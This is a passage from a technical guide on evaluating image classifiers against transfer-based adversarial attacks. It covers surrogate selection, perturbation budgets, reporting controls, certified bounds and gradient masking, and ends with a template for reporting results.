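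Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar a surrogate is to the target. The tester gives both networks the same pictures and, for every pair of pictures, records how similarly each network responds internally to the two. CKA compares these two sets of similarities and gives a score from 0 to 1. A surrogate counts as similar if its score is at least $r_1$ and as different if its score is at most $r_2$. The suggested values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ are about 0.55 and 0.35, because most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. The test should use at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, including at least one similar and one different. A regression on the test results then estimates the overall risk.

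Including different surrogates makes sense, because in the deepfake study different surrogates fooled the target on different images. But Cox and Bunzel present no experiment showing that their selection finds more weaknesses than a random one, and a regression on five surrogates would be very uncertain. CKA compares models' responses to ordinary pictures, so it may miss differences that appear only under attack, such as those caused by adversarial training. Five surrogates chosen this way could all be undefended. It seems safer to choose the types of training first and then use CKA to pick models within each type.

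### When to stop adding surrogates

More surrogates nearly always help the attacker, so a tester needs a reason to stop. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, crafted targeted examples on randomly chosen groups of 1 to 64 public ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 8/255. They tested the examples on seven other models and found that the success rate followed

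$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

where *T* is the number of surrogates, and α and *C* depend on the target and other details of the test. Every doubling therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two, but costs 32 times as many extra models. The pattern cannot continue for ever, because the rate cannot exceed 100%, and in easier tests it gets there quickly.

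A tester can use this trend to estimate attack success with more surrogates than they run. If success rises from 12% to 17% to 22% with 4, 8 and 16 surrogates, it is growing by 5 points per doubling, and 64 surrogates would give about 32%. The tester can stop adding surrogates when the estimate for the largest number in the threat model would no longer change the decision to deploy. Results for small groups varied widely depending on the models chosen, so each group size needs several random draws before the trend is informative.

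The attack method also has to work well with many surrogates. Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients of up to 30 surrogates and found that the gradients increasingly cancelled out as they added more. The attack's success rate still rose, but it stayed below that of methods designed to reduce disagreement between the gradients. If the success rate levels off, a tester should therefore try one of those methods before concluding that extra surrogates have stopped helping.

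When using a pool of surrogates, the tester can count the images for which each new surrogate produces an attack that fools the deployed model when none of the earlier surrogates did. Once several new surrogates in a row add almost no such images, adding more models of the same kinds is unlikely to change the result.

A flat curve is little evidence about kinds of surrogate that the tester has not tried. Liu and colleagues' theory of their results assumes that surrogates and targets are random draws from one population, which they acknowledge is not strictly true of public models. Twenty ordinary classifiers can give a flat curve against a robust target even when a single robust surrogate would fool it more often. The tester should therefore cover every kind of surrogate that the threat model allows before adding more of any one kind. Testing a defence that relies on a secret may also require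 many surrogates. The attack on Gmail's hidden byte positions used thousands, and a test that stopped at 20 could have made that defence look much stronger than it was.

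## Choosing attack strength and the figure to report

Even with well-chosen surrogates, a tester has to decide how large the perturbations may be, what counts as a success and which results to report. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same attack from the same surrogate succeeded 71.9% of the time under one set of rules and 0.3% under another.

### One attack, four results

Wang and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD and six attacks designed to transfer, then tested them on three ordinary networks with different architectures. They repeated part of the test with other surrogates. The table gives average transfer success rates.

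| Attack | Surrogate | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen wrong label, 16/255 | Chosen wrong label, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |
| OPS | Ordinary ConvNeXt-B | 95.5% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
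| PGD | Robust Swin-B | 78.5% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

OPS was the best of the specialised attacks, with 71.9%, but plain PGD from a robust surrogate beat that at 16/255. One of the four targets in the last row was an ordinary Swin-B, which shares the surrogate's design. The average over the other three targets is 72.8%.

Wang and colleagues argue that the first results column overstates genuine transfer, because a perturbation of 16 levels may damage a picture enough to confuse any model. Size alone can't explain the results, since PGD from the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same budget and fooled the targets only 6.2% of the time. Perturbations from a robust surrogate probably change parts of the picture that matter to most models. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help separate the two effects.

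The distinction matters more to a researcher studying transfer than to a defender, because a banned picture that gets past the photo-sharing site's filter is a failure however the perturbation worked. The site's threat model allows changes of up to 8 levels, so the right budget for its main result is 8/255, rather than 4/255 or 16/255.

### Stricter tests and their limits

Wang and colleagues recommend a small budget of 4/255 as the main control. A large budget can hide differences between defences. At 4/255, their attack through a diffusion purifier separated the strongest of the eight other purifiers from the weakest, but at 16/255 it beat all of them every time. However, a small budget can make a weak defence look safe.

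Reporting success at several budgets is better than reporting it at one. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve of success against budget until the attack always succeeds. With a budget of 128 levels per pixel, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no model can do better than guess, and an attack that still fails is broken.

A second control is to require a chosen wrong label, which general damage to the picture is unlikely to produce. But this is also harder for the attack, and Wang and colleagues list only 10 steps for it. At 16/255, one of their attacks got the chosen label 13.6% of the time on the surrogate itself, so its 0% transfer rate is weak evidence about the targets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* allowed 300 steps. Its best targeted attack from a ResNet-50, also at 16/255, succeeded 41.5% of the time on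 a vision transformer and 84.3% on a Swin network. Targeted attacks can therefore do far better than the 11.7% in the table. A targeted test also understates the risk from an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

The third control is to use only inputs that every system classifies correctly before the attack. Without it, ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* counts every wrong answer as a success, and reports success rates of 39.7% to 49.7% for 27 gradient-based attacks against an adversarially trained classifier. The same attacks ranged from 7.5% to 68.4% on an ordinary vision transformer. Most of the adversarially trained classifier's errors were probably on images it would have misclassified without an attack.

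Wang and colleagues say they applied this control throughout, dropping every picture that any system gets wrong, but their purifier results suggest otherwise. On average, the eight purifiers caused errors on 7% of the unaltered pictures. Ordinary PGD succeeded against them 16% of the time, so nearly half of those successes could be errors the attack did not cause. The control also makes the test set easier than real traffic.

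Their last control is to divide the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target:

$$\text{normalised success}=\frac{\text{transfer success rate}}{\text{white-box success rate on the target}}$$

Dividing the transfer rate by the white-box rate helps when targets differ in overall robustness, since a low transfer rate may mean only that a target is hard to attack by any route. The result depends on which white-box attack is used. OPS examples from a robust Swin-B fooled a robust ResNet-50 8.2% of the time at 4/255. Dividing by OPS's white-box rate of 13.4% gives 61%, while dividing by PGD's 32.2% gives 25%. A tester should use the strongest white-box attack available and report the undivided rate too, because a target that is very hard to fool can still have a high normalised rate. For example, a target that fails 0.4% of the time under transfer and 0.5% under white-box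 attack has a normalised rate of 80%.

### Unfair comparisons between attacks

A tester who picks an attack because its developers reported the highest success rate may pick a weak one. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compared more than 30 methods and warned that some earlier conclusions might not hold in practice. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* covers more than 100 and finds that the problem persists. Among gradient-based attacks, VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7%, while two later methods averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some attacks that transform the input looked good because their developers had compared them with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker, instead of earlier attacks of their own kind.

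The ranking also depends on the target. TIM and DIM both make an attack less dependent on the exact position or size of the picture. DIM did better against an ordinary VGG-16 (71.0% vs. 57.9%), but TIM did better against the diffusion purifier DiffPure (32.3% vs. 19.9%).

Changing the attack can reverse the ranking of defences. In the review's comparison, the basic attack on four surrogates beat DiffPure 20.6% of the time and the adversarially trained classifier 43.4%. OPS, using only a ResNet-50 as surrogate, beat DiffPure 88.9% of the time and the classifier 60.9%. A company that compared the two defences using only the basic attack would probably have chosen the wrong one.

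An average meant to describe transfer should leave out the surrogates, but the review's averages include them. In its targeted test, the basic attack using four surrogates succeeded 26.2% of the time on average with the surrogates included, but only 0.3% of the time on the nine systems that were not surrogates.

Model versions can matter as much as the attack. OPS from a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer 90.6% of the time in the review and 65.0% in the test by Wang and colleagues, although both used the same budget and image collection. Different weights are a likely reason. The review notes that recent ResNet-family weights are more robust than the old ones and recommends using them.

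It also recommends saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them. Some studies use fractional brightness values that these files cannot store, so rounding them might weaken the attack in practice.

Attack strength also depends on computing effort. When Wang and colleagues computed the gradient through their surrogate purifier once per step, the examples succeeded against DiffPure 49.0% of the time and took 2.2 minutes each. Averaging the gradient over five random runs raised the success rate to 63.6% in almost the same time. Ten runs raised it to 67.4% but took 21.4 minutes per example. Two testers with the same surrogate and perturbation budget could therefore report results 18 percentage points apart.

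### Floors and ceilings

Whatever the protocol, an attack can prove only that a model is weak. Let $A^*$ be the model's accuracy when every input gets the worst perturbation within the budget. For a fixed model, budget and set of test inputs,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;A^*\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any attack}$$

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer for a given input. The share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified is therefore a lower bound on $A^*$. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, so the accuracy left after any attack is an upper bound on $A^*$. A stronger attack can tighten only the upper bound.

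In the toy classifier, a budget of ε levels can lower the cat's score of 150 by at most 100ε, so no attack with a budget below 1.5 levels can change the answer. At 2 levels, a white-box attack lowers the score to −50 and succeeds. An attacker whose surrogate agrees with the target on 80 weights lowers it only to +30 and fails. A tester with that surrogate might call the target safe at 2 levels, but an attack using a surrogate that agreed on 88 weights would lower the score to −2 and succeed.

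The same reasoning applies to PubDef on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues measured 88.6% accuracy under the worst of 264 transfer attacks and 0% under white-box PGD with enough steps. $A^*$ is therefore 0%, and no valid certificate for this model and budget could be higher. Against outsiders who may also use surrogates or attacks beyond the 264, PubDef's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 88.6%. Its good results against unfamiliar surrogates suggest a figure near the top of that range but don't prove it.

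A white-box test is useful even for a model whose weights will stay secret, because no surrogate can produce a more damaging perturbation than the worst one someone with the weights could find. If a strong white-box attack leaves 46% accuracy, as in the tests by Mądry and colleagues, then 46% is a reasonable estimate of the lowest accuracy any transfer attack could cause at that budget, though a better white-box attack might lower it. For PubDef the same estimate is 0%, so its protection depends entirely on what attackers can build without the weights.

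### What a certificate covers

A certificate would remove this doubt about untried surrogates, but only within its stated limits. In one common method, randomised smoothing, the defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no perturbation below a certain overall length can change it. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), this takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, and typically certifies fewer than 0.1% of inputs wrongly. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast the network's output can change as the input changes, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance.

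The certificate must also measure the size of a perturbation in the same way as the threat model. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 brightness values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length √150,528 × ε, or about 388ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a per-pixel budget of 4/255 therefore allows a length of about 6.1. A certificate for a length of 1 covers changing every value by only about 0.66/255.

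*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a certificate that limits the overall length of a perturbation with an attack that limits the change to each feature, using the same number for both limits. The paper acknowledges that this comparison checks consistency and does not prove that the certificate covers the attack.

Carlini and colleagues note that a certificate for a particular set of inputs proves nothing about other inputs. In 2019 they also noted that the best uncertified defences often had much higher estimated robustness than certified ones. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so a model with a low certified figure may still have much higher true worst-case accuracy.

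### When transfer beats a white-box attack

Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under a white-box attack and 45% under a transfer attack with the same budget. Both figures are upper bounds on $A^*$, so $A^*$ is at most 45%. The white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images.

When transferred examples succeed more often than a white-box attack, gradient masking is a common cause, because it hinders only attacks that follow the target's own gradients. The white-box attack may also have had too few steps or an unsuitable loss. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues fooled a multimodal model fitted with the robust encoder SimCLIP 33.2% of the time with a white-box attack and 34.8% with examples made on another robust encoder. The gap is about eight questions in 500, which is too small to diagnose masking. But it puts the normalised success rate above 1, so that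 ratio is not always a share of the possible damage.

More tests can narrow down the cause. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that success no longer rises, and trying attacks that do not use gradients. Athalye and colleagues list further signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack
- an attack with no limit on size sometimes fails
- random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses

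*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applies similar checks and finds signs of masking in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

The comparison should be made picture by picture. If a white-box attack fools the model on 40% of pictures and a transfer attack on 30%, the averages look normal, but the transfer attack may have succeeded on many pictures that the white-box attack missed. A higher success rate for the white-box attack is also weak evidence of robustness, since a transfer attack from a poor surrogate will do worse than almost any white-box attack. PubDef shows no sign of masking on this check, because the white-box attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

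### A black-box attack with a guarantee

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) guarantee that an attack will find an adversarial example for a model whose weights are hidden, whereas certificates guarantee that an attack will fail. They propose their method for testing whether systems meet future robustness standards.

The tester gets the target's labels for 300 pictures, including the one under attack, and trains a surrogate on them. If an example crafted on the surrogate fails on the target, the tester adds it to the training set with the target's answer, shrinks the search region around it and repeats the process. The guarantee limits the number of rounds to roughly

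$$\frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/m)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

Here δ is the initial limit on each pixel's change, γ limits how fast the surrogate's outputs can change, *m* measures how confidently the surrogate fits its training set, and *t* is the factor by which the region shrinks. With their settings of δ = 0.125 and *t* = 0.99, and illustrative values of γ = 100 and *m* = 0.1, the limit is about 480 rounds. They allowed at most 500 queries per picture, which leaves 200 after the first 300 labels.

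The guarantee also assumes that the tester can fool the surrogate in every round. Suppose the target is correct everywhere in the search region. The surrogate then learns the correct label at every point the tester has tried. Once the region is small enough, the surrogate's outputs cannot change enough within it to produce a wrong label, so the assumption fails and the guarantee cannot hold for such a target. An unsuccessful run does not show that the target is robust, because the surrogate may have been poor.

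The method succeeded on all 100 pictures in each test. Using only labels from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it produced a largest per-pixel change that averaged 0.153, or 39 levels on the 0–255 scale. This exceeds the stated starting limit of 0.125, so the 100% success rate does not apply to that limit. Three established query attacks also succeeded every time on the same model, but their largest per-pixel changes were bigger, averaging from 0.180 to 0.551. The method is useful as an additional query attack for showing that a model is weak, but it cannot establish a lower bound on robustness or represent an attacker who gets only one try.

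### What to report

Accuracy across several attacks can be summarized in three ways, each corresponding to a different attacker. The mean over all attacks measures accuracy against an attacker who picks one at random. Accuracy under the most effective single attack, the measure used for PubDef, corresponds to an attacker who knows in advance which surrogate and algorithm work best. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging, as in the pooled deepfake results. This measures accuracy against an attacker who can try every attack on each input.

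The percentages being compared also need the same denominator. Suppose a model classifies 80% of clean inputs correctly and an attack fools it on a tenth of those. The model resists 90% of attacks on inputs it had classified correctly, but its accuracy under attack, measured over all inputs, is 72%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* compares a resistance rate over correctly classified inputs with a certified accuracy over all inputs, and notes that this difference partly explains the gap of up to 30 points between them.

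A report should describe its adaptive attacks in enough detail for a reader to judge their strength. Wang and colleagues tried two against DiffPure with the same surrogate purifier, budget and number of steps. One computed its gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, and succeeded 15.8% of the time. The other computed them through the surrogate purifier, and succeeded 63.6% of the time. Had they run only the first, they could have reported that the defence "withstood an adaptive attack".

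The template below uses invented results for the photo-sharing site. All accuracies are shares of the same 2,000 pictures.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's holdings | Models, data, code, queries and tries per input | Public classifiers only; 50 tries a day per account; sees whether the picture appears |
| Surrogates | Number, kinds, exact weights, and whether attacked singly or together | 24 public models of four training types, singly and in groups of up to 16 |
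| Budget | Measure, size, reason for it, and results at other sizes | 8 levels per pixel, saved as PNG; also 2, 4, 16 and 32 levels |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered inputs, and how many inputs the system refuses | 94%, none refused |
| Mean result | Accuracy averaged over attacks, without the surrogates' own results | 86% |
| Worst results | Accuracy under the worst single attack, and with the worst attack chosen for each input | 71% and 52% |
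| Bounds | Accuracy under white-box attack, and any certificate with its measure of size | 3% under white-box attack; no certificate |
| Adaptive attempts | Each attack designed for this defence, its settings and computing time, including failures | Three attacks through a retrained copy of the defence, 100 steps each; the best left 64% accuracy |
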